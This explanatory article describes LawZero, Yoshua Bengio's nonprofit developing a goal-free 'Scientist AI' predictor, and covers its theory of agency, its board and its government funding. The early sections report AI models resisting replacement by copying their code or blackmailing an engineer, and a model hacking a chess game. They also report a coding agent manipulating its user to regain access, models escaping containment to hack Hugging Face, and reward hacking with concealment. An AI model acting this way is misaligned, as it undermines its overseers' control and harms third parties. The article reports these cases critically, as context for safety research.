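# LawZero and its program to build Scientist AI

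## What LawZero is and what it set out to build

LawZero is a nonprofit research organisation in Montreal that is developing Scientist AI. This proposed artificial intelligence system would estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true, and it would have no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, announced LawZero on 3 June 2025. It had started inside Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. Scientist AI is unfinished. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, says that "much remains to be done".

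Bengio helped develop deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, which trains artificial neural networks to find patterns in large amounts of data. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, as SiliconANGLE noted in *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Until 2023 he worked on making machines more intelligent and applying them to fields such as medicine and climate. That year he turned to making them safe and signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. "I should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier," he told CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Hinton shares Bengio's worry, but LeCun holds that present systems pose no catastrophic risk, according to HotNews.ro in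 *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume*.

In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his latest research pointed to a technical solution, though he was judging a program he founded.

### The name

LawZero takes its name from Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Asimov's three laws require a robot not to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm; to obey human orders; and to protect its own existence, with earlier laws taking precedence over later ones. In 1985, according to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Law of Robotics*, Asimov put a Zeroth Law ahead of the others, which forbids a robot to harm humanity or, through inaction, let it come to harm. LawZero's own first principle is "the protection of human joy and endeavour".

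The name fits LawZero's purpose better than it fits the system LawZero wants to build. A robot that obeyed the Zeroth Law would have to act on the goal of protecting humanity, whereas LawZero wants a system with no goals, even benign ones, whose predictions people could use to protect themselves. Asimov's stories give some reason to distrust goals written as rules, since many of their plots depend on quibbles over what a term such as "human" covers, according to the SF Encyclopedia entry *Laws of Robotics*.

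### The behaviour that prompted the launch

LawZero (2025) said in its launch release that it was founded in response to evidence that frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the time, were developing "dangerous capabilities and behaviours, including deception, self-preservation, and goal misalignment". Goal misalignment means a system pursues something other than what its developers or users wanted.

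In *Introducing LawZero*, a post on his own site, Bengio described several experiments with AI models. In one, a model that had learned it would be replaced secretly copied its code into the system where the new version would run. In another, which Anthropic reported in the documentation for its Claude 4 models, the model could choose to blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. In a third, a model facing certain defeat at chess hacked the computer to win. Bengio took these and other results as signs of "an implicit drive for self-preservation".

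The experiments do not fully support that reading. As TIME noted in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, such behaviour had appeared almost exclusively in contrived set-ups, some of which included instructions to pursue a goal at all costs. These set-ups show that a model can resort to blackmail or sabotage when given a goal and an obstacle, but they do not show whether training has given it a lasting drive to survive. TIME also reported a case from ordinary use, in which a coding agent from the startup Replit ignored an instruction not to edit a system file, then tried to manipulate the user into restoring its access after engineers moved the file out of its reach.

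By the autumn of 2026 the evidence was less artificial. Agence France-Presse, in Boursorama's *IA* (2026), reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped their closed environments and hacked other organisations. In the most serious incident, two OpenAI models reached the internet during tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that stores AI models. The models were again being tested, but they attacked a real target. It is less clear how much the incidents reveal about the models' goals, because weak containment also played a part. About 225 researchers, including Bengio, wrote in an open letter that stronger procedures could have prevented the incidents, and called for improvements to both alignment and containment.

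Bengio attributes this behaviour to how companies train their models. A model first learns to imitate a vast amount of human writing. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers or sequences of actions and a reward signal strengthens the ones that score well. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero gave the name "implicit agency" to the goal-directed behaviour that this training may produce without anyone asking for it. Imitation may pass on human drives, and reward may teach a model to seek approval, at first through flattery and, in a more capable system, through deception or resistance to shutdown. In the CBS interview, Bengio compared current practice to paying drivers for arriving early and then putting speed detectors along the highway. The drivers learn where the detectors are, and clever ones tamper with them. Scientist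 AI is his attempt to remove the incentive for such behaviour instead of adding more ways to detect it.

### What makes a system an agent

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. Decision theory, the formal study of choice, models an ideal agent as behaving as though it has beliefs (probabilities) and preferences (utilities) and picks the actions that best serve those preferences. Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues divided agency into three "pillars" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), drawing on work by the AI researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark. Fornasiere and colleagues later restated the division with examples.

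Affordances are the actions a system can take. A bathroom scale can only display a weight. A chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code.

Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that serves them. A chess engine is goal-directed because its design favours winning over losing. Fornasiere and colleagues describe this more exactly as breaking a symmetry, meaning that a goal-directed agent favours one state of the world over another when everything else is equal.

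Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what one knows. It allows finer and better-aimed choices, whatever the aim may be.

Intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness all come in degrees, and so does agency. A "non-agentic" system is therefore one that has very little of at least one of them. LawZero wants Scientist AI to be as intelligent as possible, with few affordances and as little goal-directedness as its developers can manage.

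A weather-forecasting program and a share-trading program show what that combination means. The forecaster can only display a number, such as a 30% chance of rain. Its developers adjust it until its numbers fit the record of wet and dry days, and nothing in the procedure favours wet days over dry ones. The trading program can place orders, and its developers reward profit. If both programs became far more intelligent, the forecaster's numbers would become more accurate. The trading program would get better at making money by any means its orders allow, which may include moving the price in its own favour, a method its developers never considered.

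The forecaster's lack of preference has an exact form. Let *p* be the true frequency of rain on days like tomorrow and *q* the probability that the forecaster reports. A common training rule gives it a score of log *q* if rain falls and log(1 − *q*) if it does not, so that its average score is

*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*).

This is highest when *q* = *p*, and the honest report is the best one. Fornasiere and colleagues contrast a classifier that learns in this way with one whose developers artificially put double weight on one class. If rainy days count double, the average score becomes

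2*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*),

which is highest at *q* = 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Where the true frequency is 30%, the first forecaster reports 30% and the second about 46%. By LawZero's definition the second has a preference, because somebody chose to value one outcome above another and the observations did not require it. A skewed rain forecast is a long way from a plan to make it rain, so the definition catches a good deal that nobody need fear. Its practical merit is that engineers can look for such a choice in a training procedure, before there is any behaviour to inspect.

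Language models fall between the two programs. On LawZero's account, a language model that only predicts human text has no goal. Developers give it one when they train it to follow instructions or earn rewards. Even without that training, it will often act like an agent when its prompt sets up an aim, because the people whose writing it imitates are agents. LawZero therefore cannot build Scientist AI simply by taking an ordinary language model and leaving out the reinforcement learning. Bengio compares Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. It should treat what people write as evidence about them and about the world, rather than learn to write as they would.

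Bengio, Cohen and colleagues claimed that an AI system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe. Fornasiere and colleagues claimed only that removing any one "substantially reduces the associated risks". The weaker claim is easier to defend, because a forecast that people act on is itself a kind of action. If every investor reads the same forecast of a stock market crash, for example, the forecast may cause the crash. A forecaster trained only for accuracy could then score well by issuing predictions that make themselves come true. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge this problem, known as performative prediction, and propose a training method meant to remove the incentive, though one step of the method remains unsolved. They also grant that a system without goals can serve a user who has bad ones, and that access to Scientist AI would therefore need restrictions.

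Another way to weaken an agent is to limit its intelligence, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider for narrow AI systems. This would not suit the guardrail LawZero wants to build. Bengio told *The Guardian* that a guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

### The three intended uses

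At its launch, LawZero said such systems could oversee AI agents, speed up scientific discovery, and improve understanding of AI risks and how to avoid them.

Oversight is the most concrete of these. When an agent built by another developer proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause harm, and the action goes ahead only if that probability is low enough. For example, it might estimate how likely a program that a coding agent wants to run is to create a security risk, or how likely a self-driving car is to avoid a child in the road by steering left. The agent's developer would not first have to work out how to give it good intentions. People would still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is too much. Bengio told TIME that technical measures would be only part of the answer and that regulation would have to ensure their adoption.

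In science, Scientist AI would propose hypotheses and estimate how likely they are to be true. LawZero (2025) mentioned drug discovery as one field when it announced a grant from the Gates Foundation. Suppose that two theories fit all past observations equally well, but one gives a new drug a 90% chance of working and the other gives it 10%. If Scientist AI gave the theories equal weight, it would report 50%. Because it would have no goals, it would not try to settle the question or run its own experiments, as Fornasiere and colleagues make clear. A human researcher would have to find where the theories' predictions differ and design the trial.

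LawZero has explained the third use least. Neither the launch release nor Bengio's post includes a worked example of how Scientist AI would improve understanding of AI risks. LawZero (2026) nonetheless repeated all three uses in its September 2026 announcement, saying that Scientist AI "is expected to" provide them.

In his post, Bengio also says that in the longer term he wants to explore whether a trustworthy predictor could serve as the foundation for AI agents that are safe in themselves, an aim that seems at odds with the word "non-agentic." In the autumn of 2026, he told CBS News that LawZero had shifted its research toward shorter-term goals because he now expected serious trouble sooner. LawZero now aims to show that a different training method can avoid reward hacking, in which a system cheats to earn its reward and tries to hide the cheating.

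### Timeline

Most of the public milestones since the launch concern outside support. The Logic and the Government of Canada, in *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), documented the first signs of government interest, and LawZero (2026) announced a donation from the chip maker NVIDIA. The main scientific milestone is the July 2026 paper in which Bengio's team made its safety case, a structured argument, based on stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe.

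| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2025 | Bengio announces LawZero | LawZero |
| 25 August 2025 | LawZero announces a Gates Foundation grant | LawZero |
| Mid-January 2026 | LawZero names its board of directors and a global advisory council | HotNews.ro |
| Early 2026 | Ottawa says it will back LawZero, without stating a sum | The Logic |
| February 2026 | Canada and Germany name LawZero's work as a potential area of cooperation | Government of Canada |
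| 2 July 2026 | LawZero publishes its safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* | LawZero |
| 27 July 2026 | LawZero announces NVIDIA's donation of computing resources | LawZero |
| 16 September 2026 | Canada and Germany announce up to C$300 million for LawZero, which plans a Berlin office | LawZero |
| October 2026 | Bengio and some 225 researchers call for "immediate changes" after AI security incidents | Boursorama |
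| Autumn 2026 | Bengio says LawZero has turned to shorter-term research goals | CBS News |

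## Setting up the organisation and finding the people

Bengio began the work that became LawZero in the spring of 2024, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). For about a year it was a project inside Mila. LawZero incorporated as a Canadian nonprofit in May 2025, according to the Government of Canada's release on the declaration with Germany. It launched publicly within weeks. Bengio could instead have left the project at Mila, founded a company or asked a government to take it on, each with different consequences for money, control and speed.

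### Why a nonprofit

LawZero gave its reason in the launch release: as a nonprofit it would be "insulated from market and government pressures", which might compromise safety.

The worry about markets comes from Bengio's view of the AI industry. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2025, he said that companies were pouring resources into agents because they could "make the fast buck" there (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). He called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible". A company built around Scientist AI would probably face the same pressure, because customers pay more readily for software that finishes a task than for software that estimates how likely a statement is to be true.

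Still, a company would have had the best access to money. It can sell shares to investors and offer them to recruits, which a nonprofit cannot do. OpenAI was valued at US$852 billion in March 2026, and Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models, at US$6.8 billion, by Patriquin's figures. But raising money this way means giving up control, because shareholders can usually replace the directors.

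Some companies try to limit that control. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no financial stake in the company and select members of its board, as Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Taps Former California Supreme Court Justice for AI Oversight Board* explained. A similar trust might have let LawZero take investors' money with some protection for its mission. But Bengio told the Financial Times that he doubted companies like OpenAI would stay true to their missions, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*.

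OpenAI's history also counts against LawZero's choice to be a nonprofit. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 because it could not raise enough in donations to pay for the computing it wanted. LawZero may reach the same point, since a nonprofit needs as many chips as a company to train a similar model. Bengio planned to demonstrate his method on a small scale and then persuade "either donors or governments or AI labs" to pay for training at the scale of frontier models, he said in remarks carried by TRT World.

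Staying at Mila would have taken the least effort. The project already had premises and colleagues there, and academics largely choose their own questions. But few university laboratories can afford experiments on large models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs a funding programme called the Alignment Project partly to fill this gap. The programme offers researchers computing power for experiments "beyond typical academic reach" (Government of Canada, 2025). University groups are also better suited to exploratory research than to building one large system over several years, because they rely on students, who need publications of their own and leave when they graduate.

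A government institute would have had public money and direct access to regulators. Canada had founded one, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, in November 2024. It pays for research through two streams. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funds projects that scientists propose, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government directs. Bengio's program could have fitted either stream, but officials would have had a say in its budget and perhaps its direction, and a new government could have changed both. He also has reason to keep some distance from the state because, as he told Goldman, even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

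The nonprofit form therefore gave Bengio the most control over the research at the start, but the least certain funding. Its protection against government influence looks weaker since September 2026, when Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million.

### What the legal form requires

The law firm BLG acted for LawZero in "its establishment as a not-for-profit corporation", according to BLG's *Charities & Not-For-Profit*. Such a corporation has no shareholders and may not distribute its surplus to its members or directors.

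LawZero may still sell products. Patriquin found its staff working on "sellable products", though they hadn't settled on what those would be. Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero with Bengio, told him that if other developers' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, "we'll still be opening champagne bottles in this place." The head of an ordinary company could hardly say that to investors. But the remark reflects the attitude of the present leadership, and later leaders who needed money for computing could pursue sales much harder without giving up nonprofit status.

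The firmer limits on a nonprofit are in its articles and bylaws, which set out its purposes, who elects its directors and how hard it is to change the purposes later. OpenAI's example also raises the question of whether the organisation may set up a for-profit subsidiary. LawZero's announcements of its launch, its co-president and its advisory council cover none of this. They also don't state whether LawZero is a registered charity. The Canada Revenue Agency grants that status separately, and it brings tighter limits on activities and a public annual return. Anyone can search the agency's list of charities and the corporate registers.

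The announcements also contain no rules on conflicts of interest. If LawZero incorporated federally, however, the Canada Not-for-profit Corporations Act requires its directors to disclose an interest in any important contract and generally to abstain from voting on it. The duty applies when a director is also an officer of the other party, so it would cover a contract between LawZero and Mila, whose chief executive sits on LawZero's board. It would do less about divided loyalties that involve no contract, such as a director's interest in how well a rival laboratory does.

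### The two presidents and the senior staff

Bengio was Mila's scientific director when he spoke at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 (Desmarais, 2025). By March 2026 he was its scientific advisor (LawZero, *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand*, 2026).

Bengio launched LawZero as its sole president and scientific director. Sixteen days later, on 19 June 2025, LawZero named Ramadori co-president and executive director (Hemmadi, 2025, *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio’s non-profit lab*). Ramadori had been chief executive of BrainBox AI, a Montreal company whose software adjusts heating and cooling in buildings to save energy. The manufacturer Trane Technologies had bought BrainBox in December 2024. Before running BrainBox, Ramadori was a managing partner at two investment firms, Walter Capital Partners and Dundee Sarea.

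LawZero announced that Bengio would lead the science and Ramadori would lead operations and strategy. Ramadori's first tasks were to expand the technical team, raise more money from philanthropists and put a governance plan into effect. The split suits Bengio, a researcher who had decided to build a large organisation. It will be hardest to maintain when a decision falls within both leaders' areas, such as whether a system is ready for a paying partner. LawZero did not say in the announcement who would make the final decision in those cases.

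Catherine Saine, the vice-president for development and operations, joined from Mila in late 2025. In June 2026, LawZero's *Team* page also listed vice-presidents for talent, legal affairs, and marketing and communications, along with two senior directors in research. LawZero had about 40 staff but had already filled the senior posts that a much bigger organisation would need.

### The board and the advisory council

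LawZero announced its board of directors and its Global Advisory Council on 15 January 2026. The council began with one member, the former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven, as a copy of the release from Content Engine LLC shows. Jacinda Ardern joined him in March. The two bodies then had the following members.

| Member | Role | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Eitel | Chair of the board | Founder of the Nike Foundation and of Girl Effect |
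| Yoshua Bengio | Director | LawZero's co-president and scientific director |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Director | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; former justice of the Supreme Court of California |
| Yuval Noah Harari | Director | Historian and author of *Sapiens* |
| Valérie Pisano | Director | President and chief executive of Mila |
| John Rose | Director | Former chief executive of Rolls-Royce |
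| Stefan Löfven | Council member | Former prime minister of Sweden |
| Jacinda Ardern | Council member | Former prime minister of New Zealand |

Bengio wants the board for decisions that, as he told Goldman, "are not just technical". His examples were whom LawZero should work with, how it should share its results, and how it can keep them from becoming "a tool of domination". If LawZero publishes a method for training very capable predictors, other laboratories can check and adopt it, but a government could also use it to build better surveillance tools. Keeping the method secret would leave a few people in Montreal to decide who benefits from it.

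The formal division of power is less clear than the purpose. LawZero gave the board and the council a shared set of duties, which are to oversee strategy, guard the mission and, in their first year, help with fundraising, computing strategy and LawZero's presence abroad. Council members serve without pay. In Canadian corporations generally, the directors hold the legal authority, including the power to appoint and remove the executives, and an advisory council can only recommend. LawZero makes this distinction less clear by calling council members "governors" and by stating in its September 2026 release that both bodies govern it. Unless the bylaws grant the council its own powers, the directors alone can bind LawZero.

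The same release from LawZero calls the board "independent". Four of the six directors named in March had no stated post at LawZero or Mila. The other two are Bengio, who runs the research that the board oversees, and Pisano, who heads Mila, the institute that LawZero came from and still works with. Bengio was the only AI researcher among the six. The others have experience in law, philanthropy, public debate and running large organisations, which is useful for deciding whom to trust with a powerful system. To judge whether the system is safe, they have to rely on Bengio, his staff or outside experts they choose.

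Cuéllar's position raised a different difficulty, because he also joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. LawZero hopes that developers of agents will adopt its guardrail, and Anthropic is one of the largest. Because he helps choose Anthropic's directors, Cuéllar could bring LawZero valuable knowledge of such a company. Trustees own no part of Anthropic, so he would have no financial motive to favour it, but he would owe duties to both organisations if LawZero had to choose between Anthropic and a competitor as a partner, or wanted to publish something damaging about Anthropic's models.

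He may have left since then. The June 2026 team page lists a chair and three other directors besides Bengio, one fewer than in March. The September release names Eitel, Harari, Rose and Pisano, but not him. Neither mentions a resignation.

### From 15 researchers to a planned 200

LawZero had more than 15 researchers at its launch. The latest figure, which Patriquin gave in July 2026, is roughly 40 for the whole staff. Only the second figure includes managers and administrators, so the research team may have grown by much less than the comparison suggests.

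LawZero plans to grow much larger. In February 2026 Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, said that it was starting a fundraising campaign to reach more than 200 staff, but he gave no date (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). Five months later Ramadori spoke of about 100 people within a year and well over 300 in the years after that. To reach 100, LawZero would have to hire about 60 people in twelve months, more than it had recruited since it was founded. The money promised by Canada and Germany, which is also meant to pay for a Berlin office, makes this more plausible than it was in July.

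Money alone may not be enough for LawZero to hire people who can train large models, because the companies that employ most of them can add shares to a salary. LawZero can offer the work itself, in what it describes on its team page as "an environment that puts safety and mission integrity first". That may attract researchers who have come to distrust their employers. Even with 300 staff, LawZero would be much smaller than the companies whose agents it wants to monitor, which employ thousands.

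### Mila and the universities

LawZero is legally separate from Mila, but the two overlap in practice. LawZero's office is on the second floor of Mila's building in Montreal's Mile-Ex district. Besides the ties through Bengio, Pisano and Saine, many of LawZero's researchers have connections to Mila, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The launch release describes Mila as LawZero's "operating partner", which suggests a formal arrangement. It doesn't specify what Mila supplies, what LawZero pays for it or who owns the results of shared work.

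The closeness let LawZero start with a working team and recruit from one of the largest groups of deep learning researchers in the world. The drawback is that scrutiny may be less independent, because many of the people best placed to find faults in Bengio's ideas have studied under him, worked with him or joined the institute he founded.

LawZero's links with other universities are looser. Researchers from UC Berkeley, McGill University, the University of Oxford, Charles University in Prague and the consultancy Arb Research have co-written its papers. These co-authors speak for themselves, so their work does not make their universities partners of LawZero and should not count as an institution's endorsement of Scientist AI.

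In June 2026, LawZero's team page listed eight people with posts at other organisations. Five held academic positions, at Berkeley, Stanford, the University of Toronto, the Université de Montréal and Polytechnique Montréal. The others were the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and the heads of METR and Transluce, two nonprofits that test and examine AI models. The page lists their main jobs but does not describe their work for LawZero, which could range from regular research to an occasional conversation.

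Those last three affiliations matter most to anyone who wants to check LawZero's claims, because the UK institute, METR and Transluce are among the bodies that could test Scientist AI from outside. Their staff would have the right skills, but a favourable verdict would be more credible if the affiliated person had no part in it.

### Government ties and Bengio's other posts

Two of Bengio's public appointments are his own rather than LawZero's, and neither commits a government to Scientist AI. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on AI risks that governments commissioned after the Bletchley Park summit. He also sits on the advisory board of the UK-led Alignment Project, with the computer scientists Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln. Canada put C$1 million into that project in July 2025. In its announcement, the Canadian government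 described Bengio as a Canadian AI expert and did not mention LawZero.

LawZero itself asks governments for support. The federal government signed a letter of intent to support it. Lobbied Canada's *LawZero*, an unofficial copy of entries in the federal lobbying register, lists 12 communications with officials in one year. The subjects include money for AI projects and computing, and the Sovereign Technology Alliance, the advanced technology partnership that Canada and Germany launched with their declaration.

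The two sets of ties affect each other. The field is small, and the same few people often serve as advisers, grantees and reviewers. Bengio's work on the safety report gets him a hearing with ministers that few heads of a 40-person nonprofit could expect. It also means that he leads an assessment of how dangerous AI is while seeking public money for his own remedy, although the report has many other authors, which limits how much any one of them can influence its conclusions. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supported LawZero during its incubation and also helps finance the Alignment Project.

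## Paying for the research and the computing power

Private donors funded LawZero's first researchers. Training a large model costs far more than employing the people who design it, and LawZero has sought help with the training from governments and a chip maker.

| Date | Amount | From | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | About US$30 million | Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and others | Starting the organisation and its research | Raised by the launch |
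| 25 August 2025 | Undisclosed; the total so far passes US$35 million | Gates Foundation | Safety benchmarks and algorithms | Grant |
| 19 February 2026 | No sum | Government of Canada | General support | Letter of intent |
| 27 July 2026 | Undisclosed, in computing resources | NVIDIA | Training and evaluating parts of Scientist AI | Donation |
| 16 September 2026 | Up to C$150 million | Government of Canada | Staff and computing infrastructure | Commitment |
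| 16 September 2026 | Up to €100 million | Government of Germany | Research and development at LawZero's German site | Commitment, subject to a European Commission procedure |

### The private donors

LawZero had raised US$30 million when it launched, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). It lists Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among its backers but does not publish what each one gave. Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, gave through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable funds for wealthy donors. Schmidt Sciences spends part of the fortune of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, draws mainly on the wealth of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his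 wife Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on dangerous technologies.

These donors were funding AI safety research before LawZero existed. They understood the subject and could decide quickly, but they also support many other groups, which compete with LawZero for their money.

Unlike LawZero's other backers, the Gates Foundation works mainly on global health. Its grant pays for algorithms and for benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. LawZero presented the work as a way to "generate trustworthy hypotheses", which would matter to a foundation that finances the search for new drugs and vaccines. Neither LawZero nor the foundation published the amount. LawZero's total funding rose from US$30 million to more than US$35 million over the summer, but other donors may have contributed to that increase, so it isn't a reliable measure of the grant.

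If LawZero bought no computing, US$35 million (about C$49 million) would be enough to employ its 40 people for nearly five years. This rough estimate assumes that a Canadian dollar is worth US$0.72 and that each person costs C$250,000 a year, including office and overheads, for a total of C$10 million a year. Philanthropy on this scale can support a research group, but it can't pay for a large training run as well.

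### How Canada and Germany came to fund LawZero

The joint commitment of September 2026 grew out of a broader effort by Canada and Germany to cooperate on technology. On 8 December 2025, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, and Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, agreed at a G7 ministers' meeting in Montréal to launch the Canada–Germany Digital Alliance. The alliance covers artificial intelligence and digital sovereignty, and the ministers also promised to work more closely on bringing quantum technology to market, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025).

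Digital sovereignty means that a country can run important technology without depending on foreign suppliers who might withdraw it or change the terms. Both governments were worried about depending on the United States. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Cohere und Aleph Alpha wollen deutsch-kanadische KI bauen* (2026), the December agreement was meant to increase independence from American companies.

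The ministers signed a more specific document, a joint declaration of intent, on 14 February 2026 alongside the Munich Security Conference. It names three areas for cooperation: secure computing infrastructure, AI research and its commercial use, and the training of skilled people. The ministers also discussed working with research organisations that develop "safe by design" AI, and the declaration lists LawZero's work as a potential area for cooperation. The Government of Canada announced no money for LawZero that day. A declaration of intent states a political aim, and the parties normally have to negotiate separate contracts before anyone pays.

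Five days later, at an event on the sidelines of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Solomon said the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, Hemmadi reported. He didn't give an amount. An unnamed source said more than $100 million was under discussion, according to The Gentle Light's *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, a summary of other news reports. That figure is second-hand, but it is consistent with the C$150 million that Canada announced seven months later.

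Meanwhile the partnership produced a commercial project. In April 2026 the Toronto company Cohere and Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that makes AI tools for public administration and industry, announced in Berlin that they would merge. Both ministers took part in the announcement. Ottawa had already promised Cohere C$240 million for computing in December 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024).

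The LawZero announcement came on 16 September 2026 at All In, an AI conference in Montréal that had invited Germany as its country of the year. Solomon said that no country could take on such a project alone. Wildberger presented Scientist AI as an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents" and, in the same statement, as a way to strengthen technological sovereignty. These are separate reasons for spending the money. A government could have financed the best research in any country if it cared only about safety, or put everything into Cohere if it cared only about sovereignty.

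### What "up to" leaves open

The C$300 million is a maximum, split roughly in half between the two governments, with up to C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026). Germany's share would be worth C$150 million at C$1.50 to the euro and C$160 million at C$1.60, so the total in Canadian dollars depends partly on the exchange rate when Germany pays.

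Germany's digital ministry wants its half of the money to support research and development at LawZero's new German site, according to *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*, an Agence France-Presse report published by Unternehmen-Heute. If the ministry enforces that strictly, LawZero cannot use the German money to pay its researchers in Montréal or to build its Canadian computing infrastructure.

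Germany's payment also depends on a European Commission notification procedure, according to EconoTimes' *Solomon’s Berlin Meetings Put Canada-Germany AI Cooperation in Focus*. LawZero did not mention this condition in its September release. It most likely comes from the European Union's state aid rules, which are meant to stop governments from distorting competition with subsidies. A member state that wants to give a large subsidy to an organisation engaged in economic activity generally has to notify the Commission and wait for approval before paying. Nonprofits can fall under these rules too, and LawZero has said it is working on products to sell. The Commission could approve the grant as it stands, ask for changes or take many months to decide.

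Canada expects the project to create 360 full-time jobs in the country, EconoTimes reported. Ramadori has spoken of about 300 staff for the whole organisation, so the estimate may include people who build and run the computing infrastructure. If Canada pays its full share, that will be about C$417,000 of public money per job. If the jobs figure is a condition of the funding rather than a forecast, and Ottawa could withhold money when LawZero missed a hiring target, LawZero would have a reason to hire faster than its research required.

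LawZero published no payment schedule with the announcement. The Canadian government commonly finances projects of this kind through contribution agreements, which list the costs it will cover, and it often reimburses those costs as the recipient spends. Under such an agreement, LawZero could receive less than the maximum if it spent less than planned. It might also have to pay for large purchases before the government reimbursed it.

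LawZero also did not explain who would own the results. It might keep all rights to its software and trained models, grant the Canadian and German governments a licence, or accept limits on transferring the technology abroad. Each arrangement would affect how likely other laboratories are to adopt Scientist AI. A developer in California could easily use a method that LawZero had published in full, but could not rely on one whose export Canada or Germany might restrict.

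Canada announced its support for Cohere on 6 December 2024 and finalised the investment about three months later, in March 2025 (Government of Canada, 2025). LawZero's agreement could easily take longer to go from announcement to contract, because it involves two governments and probably the Commission as well.

### Reports that overstate the money

Some accounts of the September announcement give the wrong currency. The headline of the German version of the release, which LawZero (2026) issued through a news service on 17 September, gives the sum as up to 300 million US dollars, although the text below it correctly gives Canadian dollars. At US$0.72 to the Canadian dollar, C$300 million is about US$216 million, so the headline overstates the commitment by more than a third.

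Other accounts describe the promised money as already received. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, wrote that LawZero "has secured" C$300 million and left out "up to". LawZero wrote more carefully in the headline of its English release that it had received "a commitment".

Solomon met Wildberger in Berlin during Germany's Digital Summit on 2 and 3 November, where they discussed AI safety and common standards. According to EconoTimes, which still described the September announcement as "plans" to invest, Canada's account of the visit contained no new funding terms or deadlines.

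Readers can check government funding in public records. Canadian departments publish the amounts and dates of the grants and contributions they award, so an entry for LawZero would show that Ottawa had signed an agreement, though not necessarily that it had paid. The European Commission keeps a register of the state aid cases it examines, and a decision there would show whether Germany was allowed to pay.

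### NVIDIA's donation, the Canadian data centre and the Berlin office

LawZero announced NVIDIA's gift seven weeks before the government commitment. NVIDIA designs most of the chips companies use to train large AI models. Ramadori called NVIDIA's contribution "instrumental in advancing the fundamental science behind the Scientist AI", and LawZero said it would use the resources to train and evaluate core components at scale.

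"Computing resources" could mean chips that LawZero now owns or time on someone else's machines. LawZero did not disclose the amount or type of hardware, or mention any conditions. Whether it owns the chips affects planning, because owned chips last for years but need a building, electricity and engineers, while computing credits need none of these but eventually run out.

For the longer term, LawZero plans a dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C. Simon Ahdoot, Hypertec's chief executive, said his company would build it with 5C, and Jonathan Ahdoot, who heads 5C, said 5C would provide the capacity. "Dedicated" means that LawZero would not share the machines with other customers, so its researchers could start a long training run without waiting their turn, and the organisation could control who had access to its models. But it would have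 to pay for the machines even when they were idle.

LawZero did not say how many chips the facility would hold, when it would open, or whether LawZero would own or rent the equipment. Only part of the computing infrastructure will be in Canada, according to *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026). The rest could be in Germany, which would fit the German ministry's wish to spend its money there, but neither government has described such a plan.

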